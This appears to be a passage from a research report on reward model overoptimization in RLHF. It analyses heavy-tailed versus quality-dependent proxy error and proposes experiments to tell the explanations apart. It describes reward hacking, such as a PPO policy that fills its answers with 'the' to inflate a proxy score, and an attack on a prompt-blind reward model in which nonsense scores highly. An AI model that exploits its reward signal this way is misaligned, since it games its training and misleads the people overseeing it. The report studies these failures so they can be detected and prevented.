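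The two meanings are nearly opposite. If a few answers have enormous scores and the largest is rescaled to 1, almost all other answers fall far below it, which Hsu and colleagues would call a light tail. They estimated κ for 500 prompts with 1,024 answers each, and it varied widely. The Llama sample lacks this prompt-by-prompt design, but the κ estimates are not evidence for or against heavy-tailed error.

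### How fast proxy reward grows under best-of-n

The highest of n scores is usually near the level that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/n. Solving for that level shows how proxy reward should grow:

- For a normal distribution, e^(−x²/2) ≈ 1/n gives x ≈ √(2 log n).
- For an exponential distribution, e^(−x) = 1/n gives x = log n. The exact average of the maximum is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, or about log n + 0.58.
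- For a power law, 1/x³ = 1/n gives x = n^(1/3).

The table gives the exact or numerically calculated averages for distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Distribution of proxy scores | n = 1,000 | n = 60,000 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.24 | 4.27 | 1.3 |
| Exponential | 6.49 | 10.58 | 1.6 |
| Student t (3 degrees of freedom) | 8.0 | 31.6 | 3.9 |

Gao and colleagues shifted their scores to mean 0, so the exponential factor to compare with is 1.6. Without the shift, it would be 1.5. Zhang and colleagues study tails between the exponential and the power law, which shrink like e^(−x^θ) with θ below 1. Their growth rate of (log n)^(1/θ) gives a factor of more than 1.6 over this range of n, and about 2.5 for θ = ½.

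The distributions also give different shapes when proxy reward is plotted against d. At large n, log n is close to d² + 1, so proxy reward rises almost linearly with d for normal scores, like d² for exponential scores, and like e^(d²/3) for the power law.

Gao and colleagues report that proxy scores under best-of-n were slightly concave in d. They couldn't find a satisfactory formula for the scores, which seemed to grow roughly linearly in the end. A concave curve that starts at zero can't grow by a larger factor than d, which increases by a factor of 1.30 between n = 1,000 and n = 60,000. That limit is slightly below the growth that normal scores would give and far below what exponential scores would give. On the riddle about something full of holes, the best proxy score rose by only 6% between n = 1,000 and n = 30,000, from 0.897 to 0.953, though a single prompt is weak evidence.

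This comparison is original to this report, and Gao and colleagues did not present their proxy scores as a test of tails. The comparison relies on their description of the curve's shape, but the gap between 1.3 and 3.9 is too wide for a small misreading of that shape to matter. A pure power law would need a tail of about 1/x¹⁵ to produce growth of only a factor of 1.3, far lighter than the 1/x³ and 1/x⁵ tails that Kwa and colleagues used in their best-of-n simulations.

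### Could a heavy tail escape the growth test?

Even a small heavy-tailed error would be visible in how proxy reward grows with n. With normal gold reward and a t-distributed error a quarter as large, average proxy reward rises from about 3.5 at n = 1,000 to 8.2 at n = 60,000. A sample of 16,000 would probably miss the same error. The growth test is more sensitive because it reaches further into the tail, on many prompts. It also counts against a rare bonus of 10 points, which would multiply proxy reward by almost five between n = 10 and n = 1,000, while d only doubles.

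Averaging over prompts hides a heavy tail only if very few prompts have one. If 10% of prompts had t-distributed scores and the rest had normal scores, average proxy reward would grow by a factor of 1.9. If only 1% had t-distributed scores, the factor would be 1.4, which might go unnoticed. But 1% of prompts could hardly account for a large fall in average gold reward.

A change of scale is a better defense of the tail explanation, because the logarithm of a heavy-tailed score would pass the growth test and select the same answers. The test is therefore evidence only against heavy tails in the raw scores.

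This escape is not available for reinforcement learning, which responds to the raw scores. Gao and colleagues found that proxy reward under PPO also ended up growing roughly linearly with d. For normal scores, the optimal policy under a KL penalty gains exactly √2 · d standard deviations, so doubling d doubles the gain. For exponential scores with mean 1, the optimal policy raises the mean to some value μ at a cost of

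KL = μ − 1 − log μ

Doubling d by going from 10 to 40 nats then raises the gain from 12.6 to 43.8, a factor of 3.5. For heavy-tailed scores, the gain has no upper limit at any positive KL divergence. PPO is not an optimal search and may have missed extreme answers that existed, but answers it missed can't have caused the decline in gold reward.

### PPO with a heavy-tailed bonus

Kwa and colleagues also tested what PPO does when the error is known to have a heavy tail. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy and used the score of a 1-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. The proxy reward was the gold reward plus a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. They used an adaptive KL penalty with a target of 0.5 nats from the starting policy, limited answers to 256 tokens, and did not clip extreme rewards.

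Partway through training, the policy wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later it filled its answers with the word, and proxy reward passed one billion. Answers had so few tokens that the bonus must have grown far faster than the number of times "the" appeared. Kwa and colleagues say that clipping would have prevented this outcome, and they don't claim that heavy-tailed error always leads to it.

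The run confirms that PPO can find and exploit an extreme error despite a KL penalty, which the theorems left open. Kwa and colleagues illustrate the result with two sample answers rather than a curve of gold reward, so we can't tell whether the decline had the shape that Gao and colleagues measured. The error also wasn't independent of quality. In ordinary text, the number of times "the" appears probably has little to do with quality, but an answer that consists mostly of "the" is bad. Gold reward could therefore fall below the baseline for a reason unrelated to the tail.

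### Raising proxy scores to a power

Zhang and colleagues gave an ordinary reward model a heavy tail by stretching its scores. They replaced each proxy score r with

sign(r) · |r|^p, for p = 1, 6, 8 or 10

A power of 1 leaves the scores unchanged and serves as the control. If the original scores are normal, any power above 2 makes them heavy-tailed. The answers stay in the same order, so the experiment changes the size of extreme rewards without changing which answers the proxy prefers.

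The policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The proxy reward model had 0.5 billion parameters and learned from human preferences, and a stronger 1.7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. The researchers trained the policy for up to 1,500 steps using GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt, with a KL coefficient of β = 1. They measured both rewards on 128 other prompts every 10 steps.

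At the higher powers, proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, while gold reward rose and then collapsed. Zhang and colleagues say the two diverge once the power exceeds 1. Heavy-tailed rewards can therefore produce the familiar rise and fall in reinforcement learning, but they may not have produced it in earlier experiments. Zhang and colleagues stretched the scores because open reward models often look light-tailed, and their own proxy's original scores did too.

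Their numerical check of the stretched tail is also less relevant than it seems. They compare the average of e^(tr) at t = −0.4, which is 1.8 for the original scores and 5.8 million for scores raised to the power 8. Because t is negative, the lowest rewards dominate this average, but overoptimization depends on the highest.

### A heavier tail or a weaker penalty?

Stretching the scores also makes most of the large ones much larger. The optimal policy under a KL penalty weights answers by e^(r/β), so multiplying every reward by 100 has the same effect as dividing β by 100. Zhang and colleagues put the scores on a common scale before stretching them and kept β at 1. The table, calculated for this report, shows the result for normally distributed scores that start with a standard deviation of 1.

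| Power | A score of 2 becomes | A score of 3 becomes | New standard deviation | Equivalent β for a standard deviation of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 64 | 729 | 102 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 256 | 6,561 | 1,424 | 0.0007 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 25,588 | 0.00004 |

Relative to the spread of rewards, the penalty is strong at power 1 but almost disappears at the higher powers. With normal scores and β = 1, the optimal policy is 0.5 nats from the initial policy, whereas OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. If the control run settled near its optimum, it would have shown no decline even with a proxy that overoptimizes badly under a weaker penalty. The control therefore can't show whether the heavier tail or the weaker penalty caused the collapse.

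How serious this problem is depends on whether the runs rescaled rewards. The original GRPO algorithm divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers. With four answers per group, as in these runs, no answer can then count for more than about 1.7 standard deviations, however extreme its reward. This rescaling would remove most of the change in penalty strength, but also most of the heavy tail. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to occasional extreme rewards that dominate the training updates, which makes sense only if the runs did not rescale rewards this way.

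If training came close to the optimal KL-penalized policy, the collapse implies that the proxy already ranked some bad answers above better ones before its scores were stretched. Under that policy, gold reward falls only if it is negatively correlated with the reward being optimized. If average gold reward never fell as proxy rank increased, it could not be negatively correlated with any increasing function of the proxy score, including its tenth power. Stretching the scores would have made the policy reach the bad answers sooner. This differs from the theory of independent heavy-tailed error, in which the extreme errors themselves create the misleading ranking.

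When Zhang and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence penalty of order 2 to 10, gold reward typically rose and then leveled off, even with stretched scores. They conclude that Rényi divergence protects more reliably when rewards are heavy-tailed. But Rényi divergence of these orders is never smaller than KL divergence, so with the same coefficient it restrains the policy more strongly, and part of the benefit may come from keeping the policy closer to its starting point.

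Another set of runs comes closer to the theory's assumptions. Zhang and colleagues left the proxy's scores unstretched and added heavy-tailed Weibull noise with an average of zero. Gold reward again rose and leveled off. This is unsurprising if the noise is redrawn each time the proxy scores an answer, because no answer then keeps a high score long enough for the policy to learn it. The theory assumes instead that each answer's error is fixed. The results for these runs cover only Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, so they don't show how gold reward behaves with this noise under an ordinary KL penalty.

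## Experiments that could separate the explanations

The table lists what the simplest version of each explanation predicts, assuming nothing else causes the decline. The seven experiments in the columns are proposals, though published work comes close to some of them.

| Explanation | Gold reward far past the turnover (best-of-n) | Proxy scores of individual outputs | Shuffle the errors | Clip extreme scores | New labels on current answers, same total | Larger reward model, equal loss | Equal-length answers only |
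|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent heavy-tailed error | Settles toward the baseline from above | A few are enormous | Decline stays | Decline shrinks | No special benefit | Unclear | Decline stays |
| Light-tailed error that depends on quality | Can fall below the baseline | Most rise moderately | Decline shrinks or disappears | Little change | Unclear | Unclear | Decline stays, unless length is the link |
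| Distribution shift | Below the baseline if unfamiliar answers are worse | Highest on unfamiliar kinds of answers | Any fall below the baseline disappears | Unclear | Decline shrinks | Unclear | Decline stays |
| Limited capacity or data | Levels off, unless the model is also overconfident | No distinctive pattern | Unclear | Unclear | Little benefit | Same curve | Decline stays |
| Systematic bias, such as length | Falls below the baseline | Rise with the favored feature | Decline shrinks or disappears | Little change | Decline shrinks if the labels expose the bias | Unclear | Decline disappears if length is the bias |

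### Shuffling the errors

The most direct test of independence requires no new training. An experimenter would start with a large pool of answers to each prompt, each with a proxy score U and a gold score V, and compute each answer's error X = U − V. They would then shuffle the errors among answers to the same prompt, add each error to its new answer's gold score, and run best-of-n on the resulting scores. This keeps the same gold scores and errors but breaks any link between them.

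If the errors are independent of quality, shuffling them among responses should leave the curve unchanged, which would show that their distribution is enough to cause the decline. If shuffling removes the decline, then the decline required dependence between error and quality. In the small model of length bias, for instance, gold reward falls to −2.6 at n = 60,000, but a calculation made for this report puts it at about 1.2 after shuffling.

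As with any independent error, the shuffled curve can't fall below the pool's average.

The shuffle has to stay within each prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy still ranks answers correctly if its only error is the same constant added to the score of every answer to a prompt, so best-of-n does no harm. If the constant differs between prompts, shuffling across prompts would turn this offset into noise.

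The main confound is the scale of the proxy. Best-of-n depends only on how the proxy ranks samples, so the errors could be independent and heavy-tailed on one scale but dependent and light-tailed on the scale the reward model uses. Shuffling the raw errors would then remove the decline and wrongly rule out independence. One could therefore repeat the shuffle after applying various increasing functions to the proxy. If the shuffled curve matches the original on any of these scales, independent error is still a possible explanation.

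A complementary experiment keeps the dependence but changes the tail of the error distribution. It replaces each error with a normally distributed one of the same rank and keeps the overall variance the same, so the answer with the largest error still has the largest. If gold reward still declines, heavy tails weren't necessary for the decline.

If the decline disappears, however, the error could still be light-tailed. It is light-tailed in both the small length model and the earlier example where only bad answers had noisy scores, yet replacing the errors would remove the decline in both, because the largest errors would become too small to lift bad answers above good ones.

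### Continuing past four times the peak's KL divergence

An experiment could continue best-of-n sampling beyond four times the KL divergence at the peak to see whether gold reward falls below the baseline. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula implies that it does, but independent error can't push it that low.

Measuring out to four times the peak's KL divergence is barely far enough to separate the explanations. In the example with t-distributed error, about 8% of the peak gain would remain there, which is hard to distinguish from zero. At six times, the formula gives a gold reward below the baseline by 1.1 times the peak gain, whereas with independent error it would still be above the baseline.

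The number of samples is manageable if the proxy is bad enough. If a proxy's gold reward peaks at n = 10, reaching four times the KL divergence at that peak takes about 740 samples, and reaching six times takes about 12,000. A small proxy or one trained on mislabeled comparisons might peak that early. But a poor proxy may fail for different reasons than a good one, so the result may not carry over to good proxies.

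A best-of-n curve that stays above the baseline would be much weaker evidence than one that falls clearly below it. Gui and colleagues prove that measuring a best-of-n curve up to some n cannot rule out a later return to the baseline, because there is always another proxy that gives nearly the same results up to that n and then loses all its gains. PPO is a poor substitute for best-of-n in this experiment, because it can fall below the baseline even when the error is independent.

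### True quality at the top of the proxy's ranking

The closest published experiment measures how true quality varies with an answer's position in the proxy's ranking. Gui and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers, so they needed no gold model. Their main statistic, tail excess, is the share of correct answers among the top-ranked answers minus the share among all answers to the same prompts. Independent error can't make tail excess negative, except through sampling noise.

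They computed tail excess for 13 reward models on five tasks, using a public collection with 32 answers per prompt from four language models. The tasks covered mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. In 59 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the top four answers were correct at least as often as the average answer. All six exceptions were on MBPP+, the programming task.

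Only one of the six, Eurus-RM-7B, met the study's criterion for a rise followed by a fall. Correctness peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower by n = 32. The model ranked a correct program above an incorrect one 53.7% of the time. If that accuracy was similar across prompts, choosing the higher-scoring of two programs could have raised correctness by at most about 2 points. Correctness at n = 32 was therefore probably below the baseline, which is evidence against independent error in this case.

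Three other reward models clearly did harm from the start. The share of correct programs fell by 16.5 points between n = 1 and n = 32 with Starling-7B, by 17.1 with InternLM2-7B, and by 7.6 with the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron. Under Yano and colleagues' classification, this is monotonic degradation rather than reward hacking, their term for a rise followed by a fall. These reward models favor wrong answers in the first comparison as well as at the top of the ranking.

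The Starling result is especially useful because Starling is the reward model whose scores looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues. Its error on these programs must depend on correctness, since selecting by its scores did worse than picking at random. This fits their suggestion that such dependence, not a heavy tail, explains overoptimization. However, they measured the tail on very different text, and Starling ranked programs worse than chance throughout, so the result doesn't explain why gold reward rises before it falls.

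The study also tested which measurements could predict where a smaller n would do better on held-out data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, tail excess scored 0.98 and ordinary pairwise accuracy scored 0.97. The spread of the highest proxy scores did no better than chance, scoring 0.36 with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.59. If heavy tails in the raw scores caused the declines, a wide spread should have predicted them. But 32 answers per prompt give little information about extreme tails, and a smaller n did better in only 9 of 130 tests.

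In a second experiment, Gui and colleagues drew 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems and 1,319 school mathematics problems, then scored them with four reward models. No curve had a statistically reliable decline when the reward models saw both question and answer. But when the 8-billion-parameter Tulu reward model saw only the answers to the competition problems, correctness peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 6 points. The 1% of answers it scored highest were correct 3.1 points less often than average.

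Replacing the missing question with a placeholder, while keeping the usual conversation format, removed the reliable decline, so the missing question was not the whole cause. In the condition that showed the decline, the answer took the place of the user's message, which is an unusual input for a reward model. The answers never changed, so the unfamiliar format may have produced the decline without any change in the policy.

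For proxies with an independent error, the same paper recommends examining the error's tail using the proxy's scores on low-quality answers. In a plot of −log P(score > s) against s for these answers, the slope keeps growing for normal error, levels off for exponential error, and falls toward zero for a heavy tail. Using only low-quality answers keeps differences in quality from obscuring the shape of the error.

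### Choosing among answers of equal length

An experiment could test whether length causes the decline by grouping the answers to each prompt into narrow length bins and running best-of-n within each bin. Weighting each bin's results by its share of the initial policy's answers would keep the distribution of lengths the same at every n. If length caused the decline, gold reward should then keep rising or level off. If gold reward still falls, something other than length must contribute.

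Here the proxy ranks only answers of similar length. Subtracting a length penalty instead can overcorrect or leave a nonlinear length preference in place.

Binning answers by length leaves a smaller pool in each bin. If lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50 tokens, a 20-token bin centered on the mean holds about 16% of the answers. From a pool of 60,000, that is about 9,500 answers, but a bin of the same width two standard deviations above the mean holds only about 1,300. A control should therefore apply the same procedure to random groups of the same sizes. Without it, a decline could disappear merely because n was smaller.

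The main confound is that other features, including the amount of detail and the number of examples, vary with length, so equal-length selection reduces their variation too. In the programming results above, the incorrect programs that the six failing reward models ranked highest were about 13% longer than other incorrect ones. They were also more likely to include explanatory prose outside the code and less likely to include examples or assertions. Any of these features could account for the high scores.

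Length is also not always the problem. In the Tulu condition that failed, the top-ranked answers were slightly shorter than the rest.

### Clipping the largest proxy scores

Clipping caps proxy scores at a set limit. In reinforcement learning, a high limit should remove most of the decline in true reward if rare, enormous scores drive overoptimization, but it should change little if the decline comes from ordinary scores that favor bad answers.

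A low clipping limit c caps the strength of selection, whatever caused the decline. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy for the clipped reward weights the initial policy's answers by e^(λ·min(U, c)). As λ grows, this policy converges to the initial policy restricted to answers that score at least c, so its gold reward approaches E[V | U ≥ c].

A limit 8 standard deviations above the initial average would avoid this. With normal scores, the optimal policy at 10 nats averages 4.5 standard deviations above the initial average, and only about one output in 5,000 exceeds the limit. With the t-distributed error used earlier, about one output in 2,500 exceeds it even before optimization. Up to 10 nats, clipping should therefore make little difference if scores are normal and a large difference if the error is t-distributed.

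The clipped rewards must also stay on their original scale. Many training programs divide rewards by their standard deviation, which clipping reduces. Dividing by this smaller number would enlarge ordinary rewards relative to the KL penalty, much as raising scores to a power did in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

The main confound is training stability. PPO uses a critic, a network that predicts the reward of an unfinished answer, and very large rewards can disrupt its training. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) gives this as one reason to keep rewards bounded, along with the concern that very high scores no longer reflect quality. Its method converts proxy scores into bounded preference signals that rise quickly at first and then level off. This compresses ordinary differences as well as extreme ones, so an improvement wouldn't show that removing the tail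 helped.

Repeating the comparison by reweighting a fixed pool of answers, which involves no critic, could separate the two effects. If clipping helps under PPO but not when reweighting the pool, it probably works by stabilizing training. This test requires a pool large enough to contain the extreme answers.

Kwa and colleagues add that clipping can discard real differences in quality. They give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose true reward is heavy-tailed. Clipping would remove any incentive for the agent to account for huge gains or losses. If the gold model's scores were similarly extreme, the clipping experiment would be hard to interpret.

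### A few extreme outputs or a shift in all of them

The average proxy reward can rise because nearly every output improves slightly or because a few outputs get extremely high scores. To distinguish these cases, researchers could save a large sample of outputs at regular points during reinforcement learning. They could then compare the rise in the median proxy score with the rise in the mean, and calculate how much of the gain comes from the top 1% of outputs.

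The two extremes spread the gain across outputs very differently. If scores are normal, the optimal policy under a KL penalty raises every percentile by the same amount. When the average gain is 4 standard deviations, the top 1% of outputs account for only 1.7% of it. In the earlier example of a low-KL policy with t-distributed error, 0.5% of outputs account for nearly all of the gain of 7.5 standard deviations, and the median hardly changes.

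Best-of-n is unsuitable here because every output is the highest-scoring sample from its own pool. With t-distributed scores and n = 60,000, the outputs have a mean score of 31.6 and a median of about 26, so nearly all of them have shifted even though the distribution is heavy-tailed.

In reinforcement learning, the main difficulty is deciding when to measure. A policy may produce an extreme answer only rarely at first, then learn to produce similar answers every time. The policy that Kwa and colleagues rewarded for writing "the" ended up filling its answers with the word. Samples from the end of such a run would show a general shift, so sampling has to begin before the exploit spreads.

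Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that would suit this analysis. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy against an 8-billion-parameter reward model that received only the answer's token IDs, without the prompt. Nonsense can score highly in such attacks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that rare token sequences can dominate the training updates even when most outputs receive moderate rewards. Their plots of the score distribution don't show what share of the gain came from the upper tail or whether the outputs in that tail lost gold reward.

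### New labels without more labels

An experimenter could test distribution shift by training two reward models on 90,000 comparisons each. The first model's comparisons would all be between the initial policy's answers. The second model would get 45,000 of those and 45,000 between the optimized policy's answers. The experimenter would then optimize the initial policy against each model separately. If distribution shift explains the decline, the decline should come later or be smaller with the second model. If the cause is simply a shortage of labels, the choice of model should make little difference. The closest existing result, from Wolf and colleagues, used only 1,000 comparisons at a time.

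The main confound is that optimized answers are both unfamiliar and selected for high proxy scores. Labeling them targets the proxy's worst mistakes, which should help under almost any explanation in which those mistakes are learnable. A third reward model could separate the two properties if its training data replaced the optimized policy's answers with best-of-n winners from the initial policy, which have high proxy scores but still come from the original distribution. If this model worked just as well, the benefit would come from finding overrated answers rather than from covering the optimized policy's new distribution.

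A fourth reward model, trained on 90,000 new comparisons from the initial policy, would show how much the curve changes just because the errors are different. If heavy-tailed errors reappear on new answers after each training run, the second reward model should do no better than the fourth.

### Reward model size at equal loss

Researchers could test whether reward models with equal validation loss give the same curve by training a small model on many comparisons and a large one on fewer, adjusting the amounts of data until the losses match, and optimizing the same policy against each. They would need several seeds per size, because Coste and colleagues found different curves even among reward models of the same size.

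Under independent normal error, accuracy should indeed be enough. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) derives a relation between accuracy and overoptimization in this case, measuring the latter as the ratio d of gold reward to proxy reward. If A is the probability that the proxy ranks two random answers correctly, the normal model implies

d = sin²(π(A − ½))

If a proxy's errors are just independent normal noise, its accuracy determines how much gold reward rises with proxy reward. An accuracy of 75%, for example, gives half a point of gold reward for each point of proxy reward. So if two proxies have equal accuracy but different curves, their errors are not just independent normal noise.

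Gui and colleagues simulated two proxies that each had a correlation of 0.8 with true reward. When the noise was normal and equally large at every quality level, true reward kept rising up to n = 512. When bad answers had more noise, true reward peaked at n = 32 and then fell by 0.6 standard deviations, even though the proxy ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

In their real data, however, the reward models that failed also had low pairwise accuracy, so accuracy may be a better guide in practice than these examples suggest.

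A difference between the two proxy sizes would be hard to attribute to capacity, because the models also differ in the amount of training data, and the larger one may resemble the gold model more closely and share more of its mistakes. Training each size with two different gold models would help to check for the effect of similarity. If the larger proxy is better only when its gold model comes from the same family, similarity is a more likely reason than capacity.

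### A gold model that is noisy or resembles the proxy

Any experiment that uses a gold model inherits that model's errors. Experimenters generally choose a gold model much larger than the proxy. Coste and colleagues explain that this imitates how human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. But the difference in size doesn't make the two models' errors independent. If both overrate the same answers, the measured decline will be too small.

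Noise in the gold score causes a different problem. Suppose the gold model reports V + G, where V is true quality and G is noise independent of both V and the proxy. The measured error is then X − G, and its covariance with the measured gold reward is

Cov(V + G, X − G) = Cov(V, X) − Var(G)

An error that is independent of quality therefore appears to depend on it. In a related result for several reward models, Afrin and Shihab prove that noise in the quality measure adds a shared component to every model's estimated error. This can make the models' errors look more correlated than they are.

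The shuffle is especially vulnerable to the gold model's error, G. In the original proxy score, G and −G cancel. After shuffling, each answer keeps its own G in its measured gold reward but receives another answer's −G. Best-of-n then favors answers that the gold model overrates, so measured gold reward rises without a matching gain in quality. This could hide a decline caused by heavy-tailed error.

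Calculating the errors with one gold model and scoring the selected answers with another would remove this false gain, provided the two gold models' errors are independent. The shuffled proxy would still contain extra noise. Tasks with checkable answers avoid the problem, but they score answers only as right or wrong, not by degree of quality.

### Prompts with different turnovers

An average curve can have a shape that no individual prompt's curve has. If gold reward drops suddenly on every prompt, but at a different n for each, the average will decline gradually. The gradual decline in the published fits is therefore weak evidence against sudden drops on individual prompts. The average can also have several peaks if gold reward peaks at different n on easy and hard prompts.

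The source of the answers matters in the same way. Gui and colleagues found that the tail excess of Eurus-RM-7B on MBPP+ was −0.014 overall, but +0.130 on programs written by Llama 3 8B and −0.127 on programs written by Claude 3 Haiku. The overall figure is small even though the reward model works well for one policy and badly for the other.

One remedy is to align each prompt's curve at its peak before averaging, but this can create a false decline. The highest point of a noisy curve is partly due to luck, so measured quality tends to fall afterward even if true quality is constant. The experimenter should locate each peak with half of the answers and measure the decline with the other half.

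### Too few answers in the tail

A pool of N answers contains only N/n separate groups of size n, so the standard error of average gold reward is roughly

σ · √(n / (N · number of prompts))

where σ is the standard deviation of gold reward among the selected answers to a prompt. With 1,000 prompts, 60,000 answers to each and σ = 1, the standard error is 0.01 at n = 6,000 and 0.03 at n = 60,000. That would be enough to detect the gold reward of 0.15 that remained at n = 60,000 in the example with t-distributed error. With 128 prompts, the standard error would be 0.09, and the same result would be hard to tell from zero.

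Reusing the answers in overlapping groups adds no new answers to the tail. Shuffling the errors thousands of times does not add any either, because every shuffle uses the same largest errors. If an extreme error occurs once in a million answers, 94% of prompts would have no example of it in their pools of 60,000.
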